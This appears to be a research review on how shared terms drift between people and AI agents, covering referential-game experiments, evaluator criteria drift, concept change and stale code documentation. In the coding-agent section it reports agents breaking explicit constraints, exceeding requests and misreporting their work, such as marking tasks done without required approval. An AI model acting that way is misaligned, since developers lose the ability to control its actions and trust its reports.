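*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports different results with a slightly newer model, GPT-5.2. The study tested people and GPT-5.2 in all four combinations of director and matcher. The director described 12 baskets in order, the partners could write to each other freely, and they kept their roles for four rounds. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair had the lowest first-round accuracy of the four combinations, did not improve, and used by far the most words.

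In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes began describing the baskets in the wrong order, a problem that doesn't concern shared names. It also added new words to descriptions that had already worked, and some of the people who asked it for clarification eventually gave up.

Members of both teams then looked for why AI pairs had improved in one study and declined in the other. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of GPT-5.5. Half the games used a prompt that gave a general principle, to be concise but informative. In the other half, the prompt called for the shortest possible descriptions, with only one or two words in later rounds. Under the general principle, GPT-5.5 pairs wrote about 710 words a round and shortened them only modestly. The explicit prompt cut this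 by three quarters. The total length of the descriptions of all 12 baskets fell from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the last, and accuracy was still 97.5%.

The researchers conclude that the prompts explain why the earlier studies disagreed. This is convincing for length but not for accuracy. The AI pairs in Jones and colleagues' first experiment reached 99% accuracy without any instruction to be brief, and in the basket games accuracy was high under both prompts. The difference in accuracy more likely came from what the models could see. In the January study they had the transcripts of earlier rounds but only the current round's pictures. In the follow-up they also had the earlier pictures, marked to show which baskets the matcher had placed correctly. Without the pictures, a transcript doesn't show which basket "the dark round one" was. An agent whose notes contain the word "urgent"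 but none of the tickets would be in a similar position. The researchers did not test the effect of the earlier pictures separately, and they had also corrected the software between the two studies, so this explanation remains a guess.

In a few extra games, the January study paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%, compared with 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2. These results are consistent with success depending on how alike the partners are, though there were at most two games of each kind. Copies of one model don't always succeed either. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested five models in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that AI pairs formed nothing comparable to the names that people settled on. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these games, played only with copies of itself, so we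 don't know whether it or its successors would do better with a person.

### Training a model to settle on names

Further training might teach a model to shorten repeated references without a prompt that spells this out each time. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often introduce something with a long phrase and later refer to it with a shorter one. From these scripts they built pairs of possible continuations, then trained two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, to prefer the better one in each pair. For a repeated mention, the better continuation used the short phrase and the worse one repeated the long phrase. For a first mention, the preference was reversed, because a short name means little to someone who hasn't heard the long one.

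The models then played a game in which a speaker describes everyday objects without naming them. Over six descriptions of each object, Gemma's messages shortened by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%. The listener, another language model, also picked the right object more often as the game went on. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, excluding the 35.5% who kept changing their wording, apparently because they thought the task required it.

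Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to shorten its descriptions without examples of people doing so. They had a speaker model and a listener model play simulated games with sets of four pictures. At each turn, the speaker model produced four descriptions of the target picture. The researchers ranked the shortest description that led to a correct guess above any that was longer or led to a wrong guess, and trained the speaker model on these comparisons. The comparisons did not directly reward reusing earlier words, but a very short description usually succeeds only if earlier turns have made its meaning clear. The training therefore favours descriptions that rely on what the partners have already said.

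When the trained model then played with people, its messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A version trained only for success wrote slightly longer messages as the game went on. When the model was trained only for brevity, its listener's success was close to chance.

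The model always spoke in these games and the person always listened, so the study shows that people can learn a model's names but doesn't test whether the model would learn theirs. The method also would not transfer easily to a word like "urgent", because the training requires feedback at every turn on whether the listener picked the right picture. With tickets, someone would have to check the agent's verdicts against the person's, and doing that regularly would itself soon reveal any gap.

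### Who adapts to whom

There is some evidence that people adopt a model's words more readily than the model adopts theirs. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to find those pieces among 24 similar ones and place them. When GPT-4.1 was placing the pieces, its messages included the identifiers it needed to operate the software, such as "ID 10". The people instructing it soon began to use the identifiers too, although this meant remembering which number belonged to which pattern. Most of the phrases people used for pieces also appeared in GPT-4.1's messages, but GPT-4.1 used many phrases that its partners never did. It also kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have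 been enough. The number of phrases that both partners used fell over the four puzzles.

Corrections did not always last either. In one game, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece after placing it. When the same piece came up in the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed it unrotated again, and the person had to repeat the instruction.

People may use an AI's words even when they have no practical reason to. Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024), in *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle about treasure chests. An "AI Puzzle Master" occasionally played a spoken clue, which was helpful for half the teams and false for the rest. One team had called the stones "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes. Then a false clue mentioned "gems", and the team said "gem" in all eight references before the next clue. Across all teams, a clue raised the share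 of references that used the AI's terms for the puzzle's main elements by about 6 percentage points. Teams with a misleading AI tended to resist its terms for these elements but adopted its terms for incidental things, even if they distrusted it. Trusting the AI did not guarantee that a team would adopt its terms, and one team with a helpful AI kept saying "heartbreak" for what the AI called the "quadruple bypass".

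The Puzzle Master was a set of recordings, so it could not have adapted to the teams. The experiment shows that people pick up an AI's words, but only the puzzle study compares this with how much an AI picks up people's words. That study tested one older model with 40 people.

In both experiments, people adopted new words for things they could already identify, such as the stones called "gems". Neither experiment shows that people also adopt an AI's standard for which cases a term covers. If people adopt only the AI's wording, the two sides will sound more and more alike without agreeing more often on which cases a term covers.

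### A mismatch from the start

If a person and an agent never formed a pact about "urgent", any difference between them is a mismatch from the start, not drift. Suppose nobody compared their verdicts in January, and in June they disagree on 14 of the 100 old tickets. The June comparison would look the same whether the gap opened through drift, as in the original example, or they already disagreed on those 14 tickets in January.

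The results with mixed pairs make it risky to assume that the two sides agreed in January. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the matcher picked the wrong figure in nearly half of the first 10 rounds and in about 30% of the last 10, after feedback on every choice. Tickets should be easier than tangrams because both sides start from the ordinary meaning of "urgent", but tickets rarely come with such feedback.

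A mismatch can also go unnoticed in conversation. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, returned to the puzzle game and found that models seldom ask what an instruction refers to. GPT-4.1 asked about 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 asked about 16.7%, the highest rate. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, fell between them. In a follow-up, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged the AI's moves as a partner who could not see the board. Judging from the AI's usual message, which often just repeated the instruction, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. They were judging someone else's game, and might have paid more attention in their own.

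Drift and a mismatch from the start need different remedies. After drift, the pair can go back to the January meaning or openly adopt the new one, but if they never shared a meaning, they must settle on one for the first time. Rereading their early messages may not show which problem they have, since each may find their own sense of "urgent" there. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a way to record which names a pair has settled, left pending or rejected. Software that kept such a record could at least show whether they ever agreed. Without one, the best evidence is a set of verdicts that both gave separately on the same tickets in January.

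## How people's success criteria change as they judge results

A set of January verdicts shows the standards the person and the agent started with, but the person's may change. Someone who reads an agent's work every day keeps seeing results they had not imagined, and may come to judge by a different standard without deciding to. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, based on observations of people checking a language model's output.

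### Grading outputs to find the criteria

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool for checking more outputs than anyone can read. The user chooses criteria, such as "no hashtags", and GPT-4 writes several candidate tests for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests whose results best match those marks. The method works best if the user already has a settled standard to apply when marking.

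Nine practitioners who build software with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They graded outputs from GPT-3.5, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them in a sentence. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only by grading.

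Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not thought of. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first marked an output bad if any extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns, so the criterion would pass more outputs under the same name.

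Two participants interpreted the hashtag rule differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, which checked for the hashtag character and so matched only what the second participant wanted. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," and was also unsure what the rule should cover.

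Two participants graded between five and ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. But Shankar and colleagues saw people who had graded first refine their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant instead twice marked an output bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A person's grades can therefore look consistent even after their criteria have changed.

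Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people adapted them to the outputs they saw, and a working system keeps producing new outputs. They compare this to courts, which never finish working out their standards because new cases keep arriving. The comparison is reasonable, but the study could not test it because each person took part in one short session. The researchers also did not count how many verdicts changed, so their evidence shows that criteria drift happens, but not how much to expect over months.

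### Labelling the same pages four weeks apart

Ten years earlier, *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) described much the same thing in people who label examples for machine learning. A person's idea of a category, such as spam, can change, which can make their labels inconsistent. The paper called this change "concept evolution".

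In their study, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Slides presenting the research report an average consistency of 81.7%, which means that a typical expert changed about 37 labels. The experts were still somewhat more consistent than Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers.

For six of the nine experts, the changes were significant on a chi-square test of symmetry, which checks whether changes from one label to another outnumber the changes back. Random slips should be about equally common in both directions. With two possible labels, an expert who changed the labels on 37 items would reach the usual threshold only if at least 25 of the changes went the same way. For most of these experts, the changes therefore tended to go in a particular direction, as they would with drift, but two sessions are too few to show whether the changes persisted.

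Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, in which people create tagged groups within the main categories and sort examples into them. Amershi (2016), a co-author, reported in a talk that people labelled more consistently this way, and explained that seeing their earlier decisions helped them remember and refine the concept they were labelling. For example, a person sorting tickets might keep a group called "slow reports" and, when adding a new ticket, notice that they had put the last six under "not urgent".

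### The same research idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, usually about three weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper close to the participant's field, rewritten to match their format. The idea from the paper was a control case. It returned unchanged in the second wave, so a different rating would point to a change in the judge. Participants were not told that an idea would return. They scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for 7,938 ratings in all.

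The overall marks for the control idea had a test-retest reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their mark exactly. This means that a little under 60% of the variation in marks came from stable differences between participants, and the rest came from changes between the waves. The researchers calculated that one person's mark would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise.

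The mark for the control idea rose by 0.44 points on average, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.121, 95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). The individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the mean shift. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis under eight rules for handling outliers, and the shift was significant under only one, which left out three people. Leaving out only the most extreme person reduced the shift from 0.44 to 0.31, so that person's mark must have risen by eight or nine points out of ten.

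The study also tested an AI system tuned to a single set of ratings. For each participant, GPT-4o had generated 100 ideas, and an AI evaluator with preset weights had picked six for the first wave. The researchers then fitted the evaluator to first-wave ratings from 41 faculty members and had it pick six ideas for the second wave. Participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one, but they also raised their ratings of a control idea that had not changed. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea, the difference was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

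### What the Duke ratings say about noise and about drift

There is solid evidence that experts who see the same research idea twice within weeks often give it quite different marks, so a single round of ratings partly reflects chance. An agent tuned to one afternoon's verdicts on which tickets are "urgent" would also be learning partly from chance, though probably less so, since tickets are easier to judge than research ideas.

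The evidence for drift in a common direction is much weaker, and the mean shift alone does not justify the claim in the paper's title that scientific judgement drifts. If standards were moving steadily, we would expect ratings to rise more after a longer wait, but the rise was not detectably larger when the gap between waves was weeks rather than days. The researchers also had a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas in both waves, so every idea was a control case. Their ratings rose by only 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with the survey did not push ratings up. It also suggests that there was little general rise in ratings.

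Individual researchers may still have drifted. If some became stricter and others more lenient, the changes would cancel in the average. But with only two marks per person, a real change of two points looks the same as an unreliable rating. A third mark a day or two after the second would have helped distinguish the two.

It is also unclear whether the lost gain was real. The correction subtracts a single rating change from each person's result, and much of that change is noise, so the corrected figure has a wide interval that includes the original gain of 0.29. The tuned system may have found slightly better ideas, or the raters may have become slightly more generous. Without the control idea, the researchers would have had no reason to consider the second possibility.

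Zhang and colleagues also looked for changes in the weight people gave each of the eight qualities and found no significant ones. They conclude that scientists' priorities stay stable while their general leniency shifts. Stable priorities are plausible, but failing to detect a change among 63 people is not strong evidence of stability. The claim about leniency depends on the mean shift, which is uncertain.

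### When the clear cases become rare

The evidence that people's criteria shift in a particular direction is better for situations where the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the participants saw dots drawn equally from the purple and blue halves of the range throughout. For the others, the share from the blue half stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

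The first experiment had only 21 participants in its final data, but the effect appeared again in six more experiments with between 22 and 91 people each. It appeared when the researchers announced that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots fell all at once. It also appeared when they told people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, although the offer made it somewhat smaller. When blue dots became more common, people narrowed the range of colors they called blue.

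The effect also appeared in judgements of faces and ethics. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see milder ones as threats. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short study proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would cause itching but describe it as a remedy for itching.

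Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) qualified this finding in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They had 51 people judge dots, with and without feedback after each answer on whether it was right. Without feedback, people widened "blue" as before, but with feedback they became more reluctant to call a dot blue. The result with feedback matches an older finding that people screening simulated baggage miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice their false alarms. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the widening disappeared if people had just done a round with feedback.

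*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews other limits on the effect. In judgements of body size, researchers found it for women's bodies but not for men's. In Levari's 2022 work, it shrank or vanished when examples of the rare category became more extreme as they became rarer. It is also unclear whether people keep the wider concept after the experiment. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on similar sequences, and it leaned towards the common category, the opposite of what people do. The network learned from correct labels and was far simpler than a language model, so this result does not predict how an agent would behave. None of these results is an outright failure to replicate, but Levari was also an author of the 2021 study. A researcher is still looking for collaborators to run a new replication on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*,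 a page that proposes studies for replication.

### An agent that clears the worst cases first

An agent can cause this change in what a person sees. In January, 20 of the 100 tickets were urgent. Suppose that by spring the agent resolves 15 of every 20 urgent tickets before the person opens the queue. The person now reads 85 tickets, of which 5, or about 6%, are urgent by the January standard. If the laboratory result carries over, the person will start marking tickets as urgent that they would have passed over in January, such as a report that takes two minutes to load. The agent still goes through all 100 tickets, so its mix of cases has not changed, and its standard for "urgent" would no longer match the person's.

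The person may also misjudge the agent's work. Levari and colleagues point out that people who reduce a problem can fail to notice their success, because they judge each new case against the milder ones around it. The person might see a queue that still seems to contain many urgent tickets and decide that the agent isn't helping.

Prompt feedback that the slow reports could have waited might instead make a person stricter, and they might then miss tickets that really were urgent. Ticket sorting seldom provides this, so the person's definition of "urgent" seems more likely to widen. Still, most of these experiments used images that appeared for half a second, and all of them were done in a single sitting. The ethics proposals, which people could read at their own pace, are the closest parallel to a ticket queue.

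### Learning or fitting

A person whose criteria change may be getting better at the job. Teachers often revise a grading rubric as they learn which mistakes students make, and Shankar and colleagues see the revisions in their study as similar. Sometimes a category should also depend on what is available. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who sensibly starts to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. But a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

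The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have learned that it was stricter than its purpose required, or they may have got used to the model's errors and lowered their standards. Their grades would look the same in either case. Even if the change was an improvement, an agent whose instructions still contained the old rule would be working to a different standard from theirs unless someone told it about the change.

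*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) uses data from August 2024 on how people write criteria for an AI's answers. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three answers. Five language models did the same.

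After seeing the answers, all the groups shifted their criteria towards features the answers contained. Dietitians had written no criteria about layout beforehand and wrote an average of 1.4 afterwards. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether this was criteria drift or something like overfitting, where a machine learning model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

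Their data do not settle the question. The second list contained only new and revised criteria, so a lower number doesn't mean that the dietitians had dropped what they wrote earlier. No comparison group wrote a second list without seeing answers, and people who have already covered nutrition might turn to layout anyway. Some reactions to the answers also drew on expertise. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it, and that criterion would be just as useful for judging the next answer.

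Szymanski and colleagues advise having experts write their criteria before they see any output, then review outputs slowly if there is time. The first list records what the experts wanted before the model could influence them. Shankar and colleagues' results suggest that such a list will always be incomplete, so criteria added during review still matter. Keeping these separate from the first list would at least show which criteria the experts added after seeing output.

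People can also fit their verdicts to an AI evaluator's. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners who were trying to get an AI evaluator to judge as they did. Some made their criteria more specific or more general, while others changed their own judgements. Changing a judgement can be right if the evaluator detected something the person missed. But it raises agreement whether or not the evaluator was right, and frequent changes could lead to joint drift. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied tasks so that their criteria do not become too specific to one.

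### Telling learning, fitting and noise apart

Suppose the person now marks as urgent ten January tickets that they once left unmarked. Having them judge the tickets again a few days later would show whether the change is noise, as long as they can't see their earlier marks. If they can, they may repeat those marks to stay consistent, as the EvalGen participant did.

If the same ten come back, the person could judge them once among the mild tickets that now fill the queue and once in a batch with as many severe tickets as in January. Verdicts that return to "not urgent" in the second batch depended on the mix of tickets. The person could check a written criterion differently, by applying it to work that played no part in forming it, such as answers from another model or tickets from another month. If they keep disagreeing with their own rule there, they had fitted it to the examples they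 happened to see.

A verdict that survives both checks is stable but can still be wrong. To call the change learning, someone needs evidence from outside the person's judgement. For the slow reports, they could check whether customers who waited a day for an answer in February were more likely to cancel than customers with other routine tickets. The person's own explanation is weaker evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the criteria people report often differ from the rules they apply.

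This comparison has to use tickets from before the change. Once the person treats slow reports as urgent, those customers get quick answers, and nobody finds out what would have happened if they had waited. Some terms have no such outcome to check. Whether a report's tone is "professional" may depend only on the judgement of the people who use it, in which case the person and the agent can only decide openly which version of the standard they want.

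## How specifications and code keep old words for new meanings

When a person's standard changes, they can write the new version down for the agent. But in a software project, the same term usually appears in several places, and people rarely update all of them at once. Any place they miss still uses the term in its old sense, and an agent that reads it later may see no sign that that meaning is out of date.

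### One term in five places

A specification is a written description of what a piece of software should do. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a test of whether a specification is good. Two engineers, or two language models, separately build the software from it, and any difference in how the two programs behave reveals an ambiguity. Two copies of the same model might misread the specification in the same way, so the test could miss an ambiguity. It also cannot show whether people still want what the specification describes.

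Suppose the company from the ticket example wants to count its "active users". For the first release, the requirement defines them as people who have logged in within the last 30 days. A programmer writes a function that checks when each account last logged in, and repeats the definition above it in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The programmer also writes a test, a small program that runs the function on made-up accounts and checks that it counts one that logged in 10 days ago but not one that last logged in 40 days ago. In meetings, people use "active users" to mean the number on the dashboard. At this point, the term means the same thing in the requirement, the function, the comment, the test and the meetings.

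Then the company launches a phone app that keeps people logged in for months. The number on the dashboard falls, even though more people than ever use the product. For the second release, a programmer fixes this by checking when each account last opened the product. Nobody updates the requirement or the comment. The test still passes because one of its two accounts logged in and opened the product 10 days ago, and the other has done neither for 40 days.

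For the third release, the finance team wants to leave out people who only read others' documents. The product manager rewrites the requirement, and a programmer adds the new rule to a billing report but doesn't change the dashboard.

| Where the term appears | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | logged in | logged in | edited a document |
| Dashboard code | logged in | opened the product | opened the product |
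| Test | fits either rule | fits either rule | fits either rule |
| Comment | logged in | logged in | logged in |
| Conversation | dashboard number | dashboard number | dashboard number in sales, billing report in finance |

Now someone asks an agent to send a discount to everyone who is not an active user. Of 100 accounts, 60 have opened the product in the last 30 days, 40 have logged in and 25 have edited a document. The agent will send the discount to 40 accounts if it follows the dashboard code, 60 if it follows the comment and 75 if it follows the requirement.

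The change in the second release was drift, because the programmer only meant to correct a number. The product manager redefined the term openly, but the new definition replaced the old one in only some of the places that use the term.

### Comments that outlast their code

Researchers have studied this problem longest in code comments. Wen, Nagy and colleagues describe earlier work by Fluri and colleagues on three open-source programs in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*. Code changes prompted 23% to 52% of comment changes, depending on the program. In 97% of these cases, the programmer changed the comment in the same revision as the code.

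The 97% covers only comments that somebody changed, not those that nobody ever corrected, so it doesn't show that programmers keep comments up to date. It does suggest that late corrections are rare, so a programmer who doesn't update a comment along with the code will probably not come back to it.

Wen and colleagues extended the work to 1,500 Java projects with 3.3 million commits (saved sets of changes). For each kind of code change, they measured how often the programmer also changed a comment belonging to the same method. This shows where mismatches could arise, but many code changes leave the comment true. To find actual mismatches, they read 500 commits in which developers seemed to be fixing one, so they too saw mainly mismatches that somebody had noticed.

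Mismatches between code and comments may also contribute to bugs. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to find code changes that did not match their comments. These changes were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to lead to a bug-introducing commit. An outdated comment can mislead the next programmer, but a hurried programmer might also produce both the bug and the outdated comment.

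Agents now write many of these changes. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 63.2% of agent-written pull requests (proposed sets of changes) alter code without updating any documentation. The figure is 55.2% for new features. Not every code change requires new documentation, so these figures overstate how often the documentation becomes wrong.

### Practices meant to hold terms steady

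In his 2003 book *Domain-Driven Design*, the software designer Eric Evans recommended that programmers and business experts develop a "ubiquitous language", a shared set of terms that they use in conversation, in documents and for names in the code. When the finance team starts to mean something else by "active user", the programmers should change the code too. Evans suggested dividing a large system into "bounded contexts", each with its own vocabulary, because he did not expect one vocabulary to serve a whole company. A term has a single meaning within each context. Sales and finance could then define "active user" differently, as long as someone spells out how the two definitions relate.

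This would have helped with the third release, where the finance team knew it wanted something different. The second release is a harder case, because a programmer who believes they are fixing a wrong number has no reason to ask about the wording.

In Scrum, a common way of organising teamwork, a "definition of done" is a written list of conditions that work must meet before the team counts it as finished. For example, the tests must pass and a colleague must have reviewed the code. The list makes "done" much easier to check, but the meanings of its words can drift too. "Reviewed" might mean an hour's careful reading in January and a quick look in June.

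Both practices work only if people keep the code and the written agreement consistent. Studies of software architecture, which involves similar agreements about how the parts of a program fit together, suggest that this is difficult. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later. The architects often changed the description to match the code instead. This makes the two consistent again, but it can also make an accidental meaning official.

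### What developers correct in coding agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of disagreements between developers and coding agents. It uses logs of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. About 60% took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

Tang and colleagues counted a misalignment only when the developer visibly objected or made a correction. GPT-5.4 read whole sessions and extracted possible episodes with supporting quotations. A second pass discarded those that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes into categories, and one episode could belong to several. The last column below is this report's own assessment.

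| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes | Could a drifted term be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Yes, if a word such as "minimal" now covers different changes for each side |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Yes |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | Yes, if "done" now covers different cases |
| It wrote faulty code for the right task | 17.8% | No |
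| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Rarely, through an outdated name or comment |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Yes, if a word such as "fix" now covers more for the agent |
| Its commands or tool calls failed | 2.9% | No |

Even in the categories marked "yes", most episodes probably had other causes. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of the broken constraints to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. In one pattern, developers made the meaning of "done" plain by telling agents to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, but the agents marked them done without it.

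In 44% of the cases where an agent misread a request, the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning buttons for moving between pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. They seem to have understood the word differently from the start. When an agent reported that a feature worked and the developer found that it didn't, the two may well have agreed on what "works" means.

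The label closest to drift is context loss, which means that the agent did not carry an earlier decision forward. It applied to only 4.3% of episodes, but GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause in 27%, and its cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time. No label records whether the developer and the agent had once agreed on a term. The study also leaves out drift that the developer did not notice and all joint drift, because neither leads to an objection.

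Only 9.3% of episodes have a visible resolution in the logs. The agent fixed the problem in 91.5% of these after the developer pushed back and in 3.0% without prompting. The developer took over in the remaining 5.5%. In 90.5% of all episodes, the misalignment required extra effort and reduced trust but did not damage the system.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignments became rarer per developer message, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. These growing shares don't necessarily mean more cases. The share of broken constraints also grew within editor and command-line sessions separately. For misreported work, the increase is statistically significant only when both session types are combined, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreports are more common.

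These trends are measured by calendar date, and newer agents replaced older ones during that time, so they don't show what happens between one developer and one agent over months. The typical session contained only three to five messages from the developer. A misalignment was more likely in a project's next session if the previous one had contained one (52%, compared with 34% otherwise), but a difficult project or a developer who objects readily would produce the same pattern.

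### Instruction files that go stale

A coding agent starts each session without memory of the project, so developers keep instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for it to read at the start of each one. These files typically describe how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

Studies disagree about how well developers maintain these files. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), developers had edited 59% to 67% of the files in more than one commit, depending on the agent. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed. The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of project. When developers do edit the files, they mostly add to them. In a sample of 100 later edits from *Agent READMEs*, 66 added instructions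 and 19 removed some.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 repositories for names of functions, files and other code elements that had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. But only 1.27% of the references they could verify were flagged as stale, and when one of the two researchers checked 50 of those by hand, 32 were genuinely stale.

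Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. They also followed initially correct mentions for a median of 1.7 months, during which 2.6% became stale. Developers or their agents corrected 61% of the stale mentions, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. As with comments, people who don't correct a line at once tend not to correct it later.

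Both studies check whether a name in the instruction file still exists in the project. They don't measure semantic drift, because a term's name stays the same when its meaning drifts. For example, the company's AGENTS.md might still describe the dashboard function as counting people who have logged in. That line would pass both checks because the function exists under the same name.

Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, whose content they could compare with the code. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them. For 26 of the 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Some of these rules described a change in progress. One forbade a library called MUI, which the team was "actively removing" but the code still used in 132 places. A colleague would know that the rule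 was meant for new code, but an agent may not unless the file makes this clear. A search for later changes would miss this mismatch because it was there from the start.

### When the file and the code disagree

When the instruction file and the code conflict, an agent that reads both has to follow one of them. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the file required the "print" command for status messages, while the existing code logged them. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

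The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu think the agents followed the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority.

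They then added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report the conflict. After that, 91.4% of the choices matched the code, and all the tests passed. But in these projects the file was always the outdated source. With the rule about MUI, the file is newer and the team wants to move away from the existing code, so the same sentence could lead an agent to keep adding the old library. A fixed order of priority works only when it favors the current source, but asking the agent to report the conflict seems useful in both situations.

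Agents also encounter stale instructions that the project itself contradicts. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested three real examples by having two models fix bugs with the stale line left in, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. The agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, although they still fixed the bug in nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about a third more steps with the stale line than with the corrected one.

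None of the agents corrected the instruction file in any run, so the next session would start with the same outdated line. A maintainer who looked only at the finished fixes would have no reason to correct it either. If the same thing happens with a term whose meaning has drifted, an agent could work around it for months without the person finding out.

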